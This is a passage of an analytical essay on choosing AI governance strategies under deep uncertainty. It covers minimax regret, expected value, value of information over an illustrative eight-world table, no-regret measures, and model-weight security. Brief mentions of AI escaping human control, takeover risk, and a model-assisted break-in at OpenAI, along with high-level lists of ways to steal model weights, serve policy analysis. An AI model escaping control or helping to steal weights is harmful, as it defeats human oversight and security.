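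It is also unclear why a planner should accept a "good enough" strategy when better ones are available. Satisficing saves effort when someone is searching through options one at a time, but here the planner can compare the strategies side by side. Satisficing might even allow a dominated strategy that passed the threshold often enough. The planner can avoid this by using the threshold to make a shortlist and then choosing from it on other grounds.

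Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defense of robust satisficing in voting theory. If we treat each probability estimate as a voter, choosing the strategy that is best on the most estimates resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

The same thing can happen with worlds. In the example, strategic advantage and the moratorium are each best in three worlds. If the planner replaced the moratorium with two similar treaties, one slightly better in world 3 and the other in worlds 4 and 7, strategic advantage would come first alone, though it had not improved. Counting acceptable results avoids this, but there are many other voting systems, some of which need no threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their own defense.

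### How a rejected option can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose there are two worlds and two options. Option a scores 5 in the first world and 3 in the second, while option b scores 2 and 5. The largest regret is 2 for a and 3 for b, so the planner chooses option a.

Now someone proposes option c, which scores 0 and 9:

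| Option | Score in world 1 | Score in world 2 | Largest regret before c | Largest regret after c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | **2** | 6 |
| b | 2 | 5 | 3 | **4** |
| c | 0 | 9 | – | 5 |

The planner rejects c but switches from a to b, although the scores of a and b have not changed. Option c raises the best available score in the second world from 5 to 9, which adds four points of regret to both a and b there. This hurts a more because a was already behind in that world.

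The hedge in the eight-world table is fairly secure against this, since it still has the smallest maximum regret if the planner deletes any one of the other strategies. But if someone adds a reckless fifth plan that scores 100 in world 3 and 0 everywhere else, the hedge's regret in world 3 rises to 75, and the moratorium wins with a maximum regret of 60. An advocate who understood the rule could propose such a plan to influence the choice, even with no hope of getting it adopted.

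RDM has the same problem when analysts define an acceptable result as one with small regret, as they often do. RAND's researchers have defended this definition by pointing out that decision-makers do not want their choice to look foolish later compared with the available alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important that irrelevant options do not affect the choice, and they prefer a fixed threshold. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe would involve no regret but would still be a catastrophe.

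The fixed threshold seems better suited to AI strategy, where some possible outcomes are bad by any standard. It still requires judgment, as the change from 40 to 45 shows, but regret thresholds are just as sensitive. If a regret of 30 counts as small, the hedge passes in all eight worlds, but at 20 it passes in only four and strategic advantage leads with five.

### The case for expected value

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, accepts that the evidence does not determine exact probabilities. He still advises making the best estimates one can and maximizing expected value.

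On this view, someone who is very uncertain should spread the probabilities widely, so that both bad and good worlds get some weight. A planner can express caution through the scores. In the example, cooperative development loses first place to the hedge if its score in world 3 drops from 10 to below 5, so a planner who thinks near-catastrophes are that much worse than the table suggests would choose the hedge without changing the decision rule. Expected value also ignores irrelevant options, so the two-world example cannot arise under it as long as the probabilities stay the same.

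The answer to Broome is that a wide spread of probabilities is still one particular spread, and the choice may depend on its details. In the example, the best option changes as the planner varies the chance of a fast takeoff and keeps the other unknowns at even odds. Cooperative development is best at 20 percent, with an expected value of 54, the moratorium at 60 percent, with 44, and strategic advantage at 80 percent, with 45.5. Forecasters disagree about takeoff at least this much. Dominitz and Manski apply Manski's phrase "incredible certitude", which describes conclusions that depend on strong assumptions without credible support, to choosing a single set of probabilities when there is little basis for one.

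A choice that changes easily with the assumed probability may not matter much. At 60 percent, all four expected values are within two points of each other, so the planner loses little by choosing wrongly. A large error in the probability does more harm. If the planner assumes 20 percent and the right figure is 80, cooperative development has an expected value of only 36, 9.5 points below strategic advantage. The objection is therefore a reason to try a range of probabilities, but it does not show that maximin or minimax regret would choose better.

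Planners can also combine the rules. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy for each of 100 versions of a model linking the economy to the climate, using expected value for the uncertain quantities within each version. It then uses minimax regret to choose among the 100 policies, because experts disagree about how likely each version is to be right. An AI strategist could similarly use probabilities for questions with a good record of past cases and a different rule for the rest.

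### Attempts to use these methods for AI

Proposals to apply these methods to AI governance have circulated online for several years. In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues propose a simulation, not yet built, in which artificial officials, companies, workers and consumers react to policies and to each other. They argue that a figure such as a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe is little guidance unless policymakers also know what would have to happen first. As evidence that simulated people can be realistic, they cite research in which AI agents based on interviews with 1,052 people matched 85 percent of those people's survey answers. That result is impressive, but predicting survey answers is very different from predicting how Beijing would react to an American national project.

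*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) presents a working method that uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate large numbers of scenarios to help assess possible policies. The method can cover many more cases than a panel of experts could, but the ratings are still judgments, made by a language model.

The clearest use of RDM on AI policy so far concerns the economy. In the RAND report *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of automation incentives in thousands of scenarios and compared their effects on growth and inequality, including their regret. Whatever the objective, the best packages all strongly encouraged companies to improve processes that were already automated. The model does not cover lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance.

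*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to those questions. It models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed. Because nobody knows in advance how safety research will work, Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division that performs reasonably well under several possibilities. Committing to that division early has little downside, unless the safety research also makes AI more capable. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, although both figures depend on Gan's risk estimates. The model represents rivals as a limit on delay and includes no danger other than loss of control, so it cannot be used to compare a national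 project with a treaty.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for robustness, but they do not score the strategies. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Their strategy resembles the hedge in the example, but without scores it is hard to tell how much the United States would give up in worlds where another strategy would do much better.

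As of late 2026, there appears to be no working model that tests the main AI strategies against all three unknowns. The water agency could use a model of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but nobody has a comparably trusted model of an AI arms race. Supporters of RDM would reply that a model can be useful without predicting correctly, because it can show which assumptions a plan depends on. This is a good reason to build one, but the model could test only the assumptions its builders included. If they left out the possibility that a rival steals the leading system, for example, no number of runs would show that a plan depends on preventing theft.

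## Working out which uncertainty to resolve first

A government or funder without a trusted model of an AI race could still pay for research before choosing a strategy. It could fund better measurements of the lead, experiments on whether AI helps attackers or defenders, or studies of how fast AI will improve once it automates its own development. Money and qualified researchers are limited, so it matters which of these comes first. Decision theorists compare such options by their *value of information*, which is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing.

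### Information that would not change the choice

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a policy to cut air pollution from traffic. The government will adopt the policy only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is about 375, so the government rejects the policy. If research put the true figure at 200, the government would still reject the policy and would have gained nothing from the research. If the true figure were 600, it would adopt the policy and gain 100 prevented strokes beyond the number that justifies the cost. The value of the research is the average of such gains over all its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

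For a table of strategies and worlds, the *value of perfect information* is what the planner gains on average by learning exactly which world is real:

VPI = Σ p(w) × [max over s of u(s, w)] − max over s of [Σ p(w) × u(s, w)]

In the first term, the planner learns which world they are in and then picks the best strategy for it. In the second, they must pick one strategy for all the possible worlds. The difference between the two terms is the most that any research could be worth, because no study can provide more than a complete answer.

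Usually the planner can hope to learn only one variable. If X is that variable and x stands for its possible values, the value of learning it is

VI(X) = Σ p(x) × [max over s of EV(s | x)] − max over s of EV(s)

Here EV(s | x) is the expected value of strategy s when the planner knows that X equals x but is still unsure about everything else.

Neither quantity can be negative for a planner who maximizes expected value and is free to ignore what the research finds. Either can be zero, though, if the same strategy is best whatever the answer. Chávez and Henrion (2013) point out in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* that a variable can strongly affect the outcome without affecting which decision is best. Suppose that in the eight-world example the planner is 90 percent sure that the lead is large. Strategic advantage then has an expected score of 55 if the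 balance favors offense and 70 if it favors defense. It is the best choice in both cases, so learning the balance beforehand is worth nothing.

### Working the table

With even odds on all three unknowns, cooperative development has the highest expected value, 45. A planner who knew which of the eight possible worlds was real could always choose the strategy that scores highest in it. Those eight top scores average 66.25 (530 / 8), so perfect information is worth 66.25 − 45 = 21.25 points.

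To find the value of learning only the lead, the planner averages each strategy's scores over the four worlds with a large lead, and then over the four with a small one:

| Strategy | Large lead | Small lead |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | **67.5** | 17.5 |
| Cooperative development | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Moratorium | 40 | **47.5** |
| Hedge | 47.5 | 41.25 |

If the lead turns out to be large, the planner chooses strategic advantage and expects 67.5. If it is small, the planner chooses the moratorium and expects 47.5. Each answer is equally likely, so the expected score is 0.5 × 67.5 + 0.5 × 47.5 = 57.5, which is 12.5 points better than choosing without knowing. The same calculation for the other unknowns gives:

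| What the planner learns | Choice after each answer | Expected score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Large: strategic advantage. Small: moratorium | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| Offense–defense balance | Offense: moratorium. Defense: cooperative development | 56.25 | 11.25 |
| Takeoff speed | Fast: strategic advantage. Slow: cooperative development | 53.75 | 8.75 |
| All three | Best strategy in each world | 66.25 | 21.25 |

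The three separate values add up to 32.5 points, far more than the 21.25 that all three are worth together, because the sum counts some gains twice. In world 3, where the lead is small and offense has the advantage, cooperative development scores 10 and the moratorium scores 50. Learning either fact would make the planner switch to the moratorium and gain 40 points, but the planner can make that switch only once. A planner who already knows the lead would therefore gain only 6.25 points from learning the balance, instead of 11.25.

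Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, prove that one source of information can lower the value of another only if the first might change the decision. Otherwise, it leaves the other's value unchanged or raises it. Suppose the chance of a large lead is 80 percent. Knowing the balance alone is then worth nothing, because strategic advantage is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the balance is. Knowing the lead alone is worth 6 points, but knowing both is worth 8.5, because if the lead is small, the planner needs to know the balance to choose between a moratorium and cooperative development. A funder who scored research proposals one at a time would reject the study of the balance and lose the extra 2.5 points.

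### How prior beliefs change the ranking

If the planner is instead 90 percent sure that the lead is small, with even odds still on the other two unknowns, the moratorium becomes the best choice, at 46.75 points. Learning the offense–defense balance is now worth 12.5 points and learning takeoff speed 7.75. Learning the size of the lead, previously the most valuable of the three, is worth only 2.75.

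The lead falls to last place because the planner almost knows it already. There is a 10 percent chance of finding out that the lead is large, in which case switching to strategic advantage gains 27.5 points, for an expected gain of 2.75. The offense–defense balance determines which of the two strategies that do best with a small lead is better. There is an even chance of finding out that defense has the advantage, in which case the planner gains 25 points by switching from the moratorium to cooperative development.

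We should therefore expect people who disagree about AI to disagree about what to study, and there is some evidence that they do. For *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions about events that might change people's minds about the risk of human extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would move their own beliefs. They expected questions about concrete harm to move their beliefs most, such as whether AI will cause large-scale deaths that governments fail to respond to well. The experts tended to put more weight on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between people worried about AI and skeptics. The worried group's most informative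 questions were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI.

The samples were small. The Institute also measured how much an answer would change a belief about extinction, while the value of information in this section depends on whether the answer would change anyone's plans. A question could score well on the Institute's measure and still be useless to a planner who would choose the same strategy at every level of risk the answer could imply. To adapt the method, one could ask forecasters which strategy they would support after each possible answer.

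### Imperfect evidence

Real studies rarely settle a question. Suppose a test of the offense–defense balance gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever side has the advantage, and the planner starts from even odds. If the test indicates that offense has the advantage, that becomes 80 percent likely, and the moratorium is the best choice, with an expected value of 0.8 × 47.5 + 0.2 × 40 = 46. If the test indicates defense, cooperative development is best, with an expected value of 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 25 = 57. The two results are equally likely, so the expected value with the test is 51.5. Without the test it is 45, so the test is worth 6.5 points, a little over half of what certainty would be worth.

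A test that is right 60 percent of the time is worth only 1.75 points. Below about 53 percent accuracy, the test is worth nothing, even if it is slightly better than a coin toss, because the planner would choose cooperative development whatever the result.

The planner should subtract each study's cost from its value, as Jackson and colleagues do, and compare the results. This can reverse the ranking, and so can differences in accuracy. With even odds, knowing the lead for certain is worth more than knowing takeoff speed for certain, but a test of the lead that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 6.75 points, less than the 8.75 for certainty about takeoff speed.

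### The case for each unknown

In an early attempt to rank the unknowns, Kokotajlo and Nabeshima (2021), in *Poll*, asked users of the web forum LessWrong to propose and vote on the variables that matter most for predicting and influencing how AI goes. The "alignment tax", meaning how much harder it is to build an aligned AI than an unaligned one, came first with a score of 18. Whether one organization or many would control the most powerful AI came second with 10, and takeoff speed received 3. Nobody proposed the offense–defense balance. The closest entry, on how well society would stand up to a mildly superintelligent agent, received 1.

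The poll was informal, and entries posted later had less time to collect votes. It is still a reminder that many people would rank alignment difficulty, which the eight-world example averages over, above all three unknowns. Kokotajlo also distinguished a question's importance from the value of answering it. When a user suggested asking how much advanced AI would depend on unusual hardware, he called the question interesting but "too predictable", since he was already fairly confident that special chips would make only a modest difference.

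The argument for studying takeoff speed first is that it determines how much time people will have to notice and correct mistakes. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and help train stronger ones. Those plans work less well if the stronger systems pull far ahead within weeks. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth having AI arrive earlier if it then improves more slowly. If that is right, it matters a lot which conditions make a takeoff slow.

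Takeoff speed can be very important without being worth studying first. If a government would create the same emergency powers and build the same secure data centers for a fast takeoff as for a slow one, learning the speed would not change those decisions. Knowing the speed would matter mainly for choices that a fast takeoff would reverse, such as whether to rely on rules that take years to write.

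The *lead* determines whether the front-runner can be careful without being overtaken. It also separates the strategies more sharply than either of the other unknowns in the example. Strategic advantage averages 67.5 with a large lead and 17.5 with a small one.

The weakness of this case is that theft, or the chosen strategy itself, can change the lead after someone has measured it. The planner needs to know how large the lead would be under each strategy, and today's test scores are only partial evidence of that.

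The *offense–defense balance* determines whether a world with widely available advanced AI is survivable. If such a world isn't survivable, rules that allow the technology to spread will fail however well regulators enforce them. The skeptics' interest in lethal technologies suggests that evidence about the balance might also persuade people who are not persuaded by theoretical arguments about misaligned AI.

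The offense–defense balance probably differs between domains. AI might help defenders find and fix software flaws while helping attackers design pathogens. A planner who tested only cybersecurity might then conclude that wide access was safe, and be badly wrong about biology. The balance also depends on how much defenders invest, so a government that learns that offense has the advantage may be able to shift the balance by investing more in defense.

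Takeoff speed seems to be the weakest candidate to resolve first. Whether to start with the lead or the offense–defense balance depends heavily on how sure the planner is about the lead. Someone who thinks the leading countries are nearly level has little to gain from measuring the gap again, and would do better to find out whether wide access to AI is survivable.

### Leverage in short and long timelines

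How much a world is worth planning for depends on both its probability and how much difference a planner's efforts would make there. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* calls the second factor "leverage" and distinguishes it from probability. A funder who has three times as much leverage in one scenario as in another, but thinks it one-fifth as likely, should give it less weight. Leverage is related to the value of information, because if every available strategy would do equally well in some world, a planner gains nothing from knowing they are in it.

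The note compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The timeline affects two of the three unknowns, the lead and takeoff speed. If automation comes in 2027, Forethought expects the front-runner to be American, but by 2045 it thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. It also expects a slower takeoff on longer timelines, partly because AI is likely to speed up software first and the slower work of designing and producing chips later.

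People often argue that short timelines offer more leverage because the risk of AI taking over is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought replies in a note that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, so the benefit of such work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without a takeover. Two of the note's authors estimated that such a future would be 29 and 54 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. By those estimates, lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

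Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, so they should focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on timelines of around 2045.

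These figures are fragile. The authors say they might easily have found the 2027 future most valuable if they had made the estimates on a different day. The estimates also treat a future with more Chinese influence as worse, which a planner in Beijing would presumably dispute. The distinction between leverage and probability is more useful than the numbers, as is the conclusion that a researcher and a funder with the same beliefs may have good reason to prepare for different worlds.

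### How soon and how cheaply each can be learned

The lead is the easiest of the three to study. Independent testers can cheaply run both countries' public models on the same tasks soon after release, and can repeat the measurement several times a year. They cannot see unreleased models, and they still have to convert the gap in scores into a lead in months.

Testing the offense–defense balance is more expensive. In cybersecurity, researchers can give the same AI model to a team of attackers and a team of defenders and compare the results. In biology, a realistic test of the attacker's side would be dangerous, so researchers must rely on partial substitutes, such as testing whether a model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks. Results from current models may also not hold for their successors. The test a government could buy might be closer to the example's 60 percent accuracy than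 to its 80 percent.

A more serious problem with takeoff speed is that the planner may learn it only once the takeoff is under way. With even odds, the planner in the example starts with cooperative development, which is also the best strategy in a slow takeoff, so learning that the takeoff will be slow changes nothing. All of the 8.75 points come from learning that it will be fast and switching to strategic advantage, which gains 17.5 points half of the time. But a fast takeoff leaves the least time to switch. If the planner could recognize only one fast takeoff in five early enough, the information would be worth 1.75 points, the same as the weak test of the balance.

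Earlier evidence may still help. Companies can measure how much AI already speeds up their own research, and the November estimate for Anthropic was an attempt to do this. This evidence is most useful if it arrives before governments have to commit themselves.

Some questions can wait because much more capable AI will be able to help answer them. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will soon do over a hundred times as much work on a question as people could do now, and otherwise no extra work gets done, studying the question today is worth roughly half as much as it would be without that prospect. If the chance is 90 percent, studying it today is worth about a tenth as much. How to divide the resources of other star systems is a good question to postpone. Lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance are poor ones to postpone, because governments must choose how to handle the early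 stages of AI-driven research before they can count on AI's help, and in a fast takeoff that help might come only after the important choices.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

All of these calculations use probabilities, which are hard to assign under deep uncertainty. A planner who doesn't know the chance of a fast takeoff can't calculate exactly how much learning the takeoff speed would be worth.

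In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) calculates the value of information for every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. One example compares standard care for chemotherapy patients with a treatment that reduces side effects. Different readings of the medical evidence give 12 sets of probabilities, and Iskandar also allows mixtures of them. Perfect information is worth about £329 per patient under the reference set, and between £84 and £514 across all of them. If the hospital pays for research only when perfect information is worth at least £50 per patient, the requirement is met under every set. A requirement of £800 is never met, and whether £250 is met depends on which probabilities the hospital uses. The hospital would not see that dependence if it calculated only the £329 figure.

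The same approach works on the eight-world table. Each row below changes one belief and keeps the other two unknowns at even odds, with the most valuable unknown in bold:

| Belief | Best strategy for now | Value of learning lead | Value of learning balance | Value of learning takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on everything | Cooperative development | **12.5** | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| 80% large lead | Strategic advantage | **6** | 0 | 4.5 |
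| 80% small lead | Moratorium | 5.5 | **12.5** | 8 |
| 80% fast takeoff | Strategic advantage | **15** | 4 | 4.5 |
| 80% slow takeoff | Cooperative development | 4 | **9** | 3.5 |
| 80% offense advantage | Moratorium | **11.5** | 5 | 0 |
| 80% defense advantage | Cooperative development | **7** | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The ranking changes with the planner's beliefs. The lead comes first in five rows and the balance in two. Takeoff speed comes first in none, but it does if the planner changes two beliefs at once, to an 80 percent chance of a large lead and an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage. Learning the takeoff speed is then worth 8.4 points, learning the lead 6.8 and learning the balance nothing.

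Resolving uncertainty about the lead is worth at least 4 points in every row, so a measurement that settled it using resources equivalent to 3 points would be justified under any of these beliefs. A study of the offense–defense balance or takeoff speed that used the same resources would not be justified under all of them, because resolving either uncertainty is worth nothing in one row.

Iskandar shows that checking only the extreme probabilities can give a misleading value for information about a single variable. Learning the lead is worth 6 points when the chance of a large lead is 80 percent, and 5.5 points when it is 20 percent. The value peaks at 13.3 points when the chance is about 56 percent, because strategic advantage and cooperative development are then tied.

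Planners who reject probabilities altogether can use a different decision rule, but this may also change the ranking. Under maximin, the planner chooses the moratorium, which guarantees 30 points. Knowing the lead would not improve that guarantee, because if the lead is small, no strategy guarantees more than 30. Knowing either the balance or takeoff speed would raise it to 40. Knowing the lead, which ranks first under expected value with even odds, is therefore worth nothing under maximin.

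For a planner who uses expected value and starts near even odds, it makes sense to study the lead first, because the result determines whether the more expensive study of the offense–defense balance is needed. If the lead is large, strategic advantage is the best choice whether offense or defense is favored, so the planner doesn't need to pay for the second study. If the lead is small, learning the balance is worth 12.5 points.

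## Testing whether a measure is really no-regret

A no-regret measure is worth taking whatever further research finds, so a planner can act without waiting for the research. People who disagree about the future can all support such a measure, so advocates are tempted to apply the label to measures that would do harm in some possible futures.

Despite the name, a measure counts as no-regret if adopting it is better than leaving it out, even if it is not the best option available. A government could therefore adopt every no-regret measure on offer and still be following the wrong strategy.

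### The test step by step

The planner starts by describing the measure precisely and listing all its drawbacks. The financial cost is usually the easiest to state. The list should also include delay and the use of political capital, since a minister who spends a year getting one law passed may be unable to pass another. Rivals may react too. Chip controls, for example, give a rival a reason to make its own chips, and in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

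Next, the planner estimates the measure's benefit B and cost C in each world w, keeping the rest of the strategy fixed. The measure m is no-regret if

B(m, w) − C(m, w) > 0 for every world w.

The planner then looks for worlds in which the measure does harm, including worlds the table leaves out. The measure's opponents are good people to ask. Robust Decision Making applies the same search to whole plans. Finally, the planner compares the measure with the next best use of the same money and people.

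Suppose a government that has chosen cooperative development is considering a package of security upgrades for AI companies. The table uses the same scale and eight worlds as the worked example, and its numbers are also invented. The package's expense and the slower research it causes subtract 2 points in every world.

| World | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
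| Benefit | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Net benefit | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **−1** | 3 |
| Net benefit if close rivals react | 7 | 5 | 1 | **−1** | 4 | 2 | **−2** | **−4** | 1.5 |

If rivals don't react, the package fails only in world 8, where takeoff is slow, the lead is small and defense has the advantage. There is little to steal there, and defenders can cope with most of what leaks. The package is therefore *low-regret*, meaning it loses a little in some worlds and gains more in others. It may be an excellent bet, but someone who is sure that the real world is world 8 has good reason to oppose it. Small losses also add up. Ten measures that each lose one point in world 8 would together lose 10 points there.

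The last row assumes that a rival close behind sees the new secrecy as preparation for a sprint and speeds up, which subtracts another 3 points in the four worlds with a small lead. The package now does harm in three worlds.

Now suppose the government could spend the same money on vaccines and software repairs, for a net gain of 2 points in every world. That alternative is no-regret. The security package still averages more if rivals do not react, 3 points to 2, but less if they do. So a measure can pass the test without being the best use of the money.

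### The Washington roundtable

On September 18, 2025, about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the United States Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence. The organizers were the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI and helped pay for the event. They asked participants, among other things, which "no-regrets" actions the government could take.

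The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes no-regret measures as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions. Participants applied the term most directly to contingency planning and war games, in which officials rehearse their response to a crisis such as an AI system escaping human control. The report's conclusion also applies it to clearer ways of describing AI capabilities, stronger channels between government and AI developers, and better coordination among agencies.

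The Federation drew up six policy options from the discussion and its own later analysis. Four of them cover the steps above, including a coordination center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The other two are government capacity to test AI systems and closer work with allies. The report says that individual participants don't necessarily endorse any of the options.

This agreement is some evidence that the measures have no glaring flaw, and better evidence that they are politically acceptable, but it is weaker evidence than a world-by-world test. The Federation's definition does not mention cost, and the report neither estimates each option's cost nor looks for a world in which the option would do harm. Vague proposals are also easier to agree on. Someone who wants to win a race with China and someone who wants to stop it could both support "planning" but would probably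 disagree about the plans. Because the meeting kept speakers anonymous, outsiders can't check who agreed with what.

In a more cautious background paper for the meeting, the Federation's Oliver Stephenson warned that some measures might be essential if human-level AI is imminent, but unnecessary or counterproductive if AI develops gradually. The paper's long list of options included safeguarding model weights, which the final menu omitted.

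War games are close to no-regret. They require little beyond officials' time, and the practice is useful in any emergency. They could do harm if a rival learned of an exercise that simulated an attack on its data centers and mistook it for a real plan, but a government can reduce that danger by choosing scenarios carefully. A permanent coordination center needs more scrutiny, because it would take experienced staff from agencies that already have too few people who understand AI.

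### What it takes to protect a model

Security at AI companies is a harder case, though it looks like an obvious no-regret measure because supporters of all three main strategies have reasons to want it.

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the most important thing to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, needs only enough chips to run the model, and can remove its safeguards.

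In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report that set out five security levels for protecting AI model weights, which the industry still uses. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They include bribing employees, tampering with equipment before delivery and picking up signals that leak from hardware. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops professionals looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and many disloyal insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are designed against attackers working for governments, and level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable governments even when the theft is a top priority for them.

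*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in March, describes what level 5 would require. It assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it. To resist it, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay inside enclaves, each in a single building, and physical limits on outgoing data would make the weights slow to copy even if every other defense failed. Staff would need intensive vetting, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

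These rules might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

As well as stealing model weights, a rival could learn a valuable research method from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find 44 ways to steal such knowledge, and conclude that protecting it from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication.

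### How secure the leading developers are

Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews that the Financial Times described on December 4, 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story, which relies on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer's security was good enough.

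In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting program, so it was not a theft, and breaking into a company's systems is not the same as taking its model weights. Their success is still a bad sign, because a government could use far more resources than a small team.

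The *International AI Safety Report* reports no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a leading model's weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy agency would try to keep a theft secret.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale level 5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and require government involvement. A company that paid for very strong security on its own would fall behind competitors that did not. Nevo therefore recommends that the United States develop the tools and pilot sites now but leave open when to use them. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

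### Where security helps

Security preserves a lead by preventing theft of the weights, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make racing worse. This benefit is greatest in worlds 1 and 2, where the lead is large and a fast takeoff makes every month of it matter. A rival that is two weeks behind would gain only two weeks by stealing the weights.

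Protecting the weights also leaves rivals other ways to copy a model's capabilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, in September 2026, American security agencies said six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from leading American models through large-scale distillation. Distillation needs only a model's answers, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose some of its lead through its own product.

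If offense has the advantage, keeping a dangerous model away from criminals and terrorists could matter more than the lead. But security can delay the spread of a capability only until someone else releases a similar model. Chinese developers have embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download, and researchers told CBS News that this is narrowing the gap with the United States. If open models are nine months behind, even perfect security keeps a capability from spreading for only about nine months. Defenders could use that time to prepare, but the benefit is small if they don't.

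Security also makes a pause safer. Suppose the leading developer is nine months ahead and stops training new models. If its weights are secure, it can pause for up to nine months before its rival catches up. If the rival steals them on the first day, the lead is gone and the rival can carry on from the leader's best model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could monitor how a country uses a powerful model only if they could watch every running copy of it. Keeping the weights in a few data centers would also help an international agreement, because it would make this monitoring more practical. However, the other side must be able to confirm that the weights have stayed there, and companies do not normally design their security so that foreign inspectors can check it.

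### Where security could do harm

Better security might encourage racing. Suppose a sprint would give a company a six-month lead, but there is a 50 percent chance that a rival immediately steals the result and wipes out the lead. The company's expected lead is then three months. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 10 percent, the expected lead rises to 5.4 months, which makes sprinting more attractive.

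The same 5.4 months would also give a careful company more time for safety work. The effect of security on racing therefore depends on what the leader wants to do with its lead, and no study seems to have measured which effect is larger. A government could try to get the benefit without the extra racing by making its security help conditional on commitments about how the company will use the time.

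A second problem is that many of the rules that keep spies out also make it harder for regulators, independent researchers and the public to see what a company is building. An employee who discovers a serious danger may also find it harder to warn anyone. This secrecy would be most harmful in a fast takeoff, when outsiders would already see very little.

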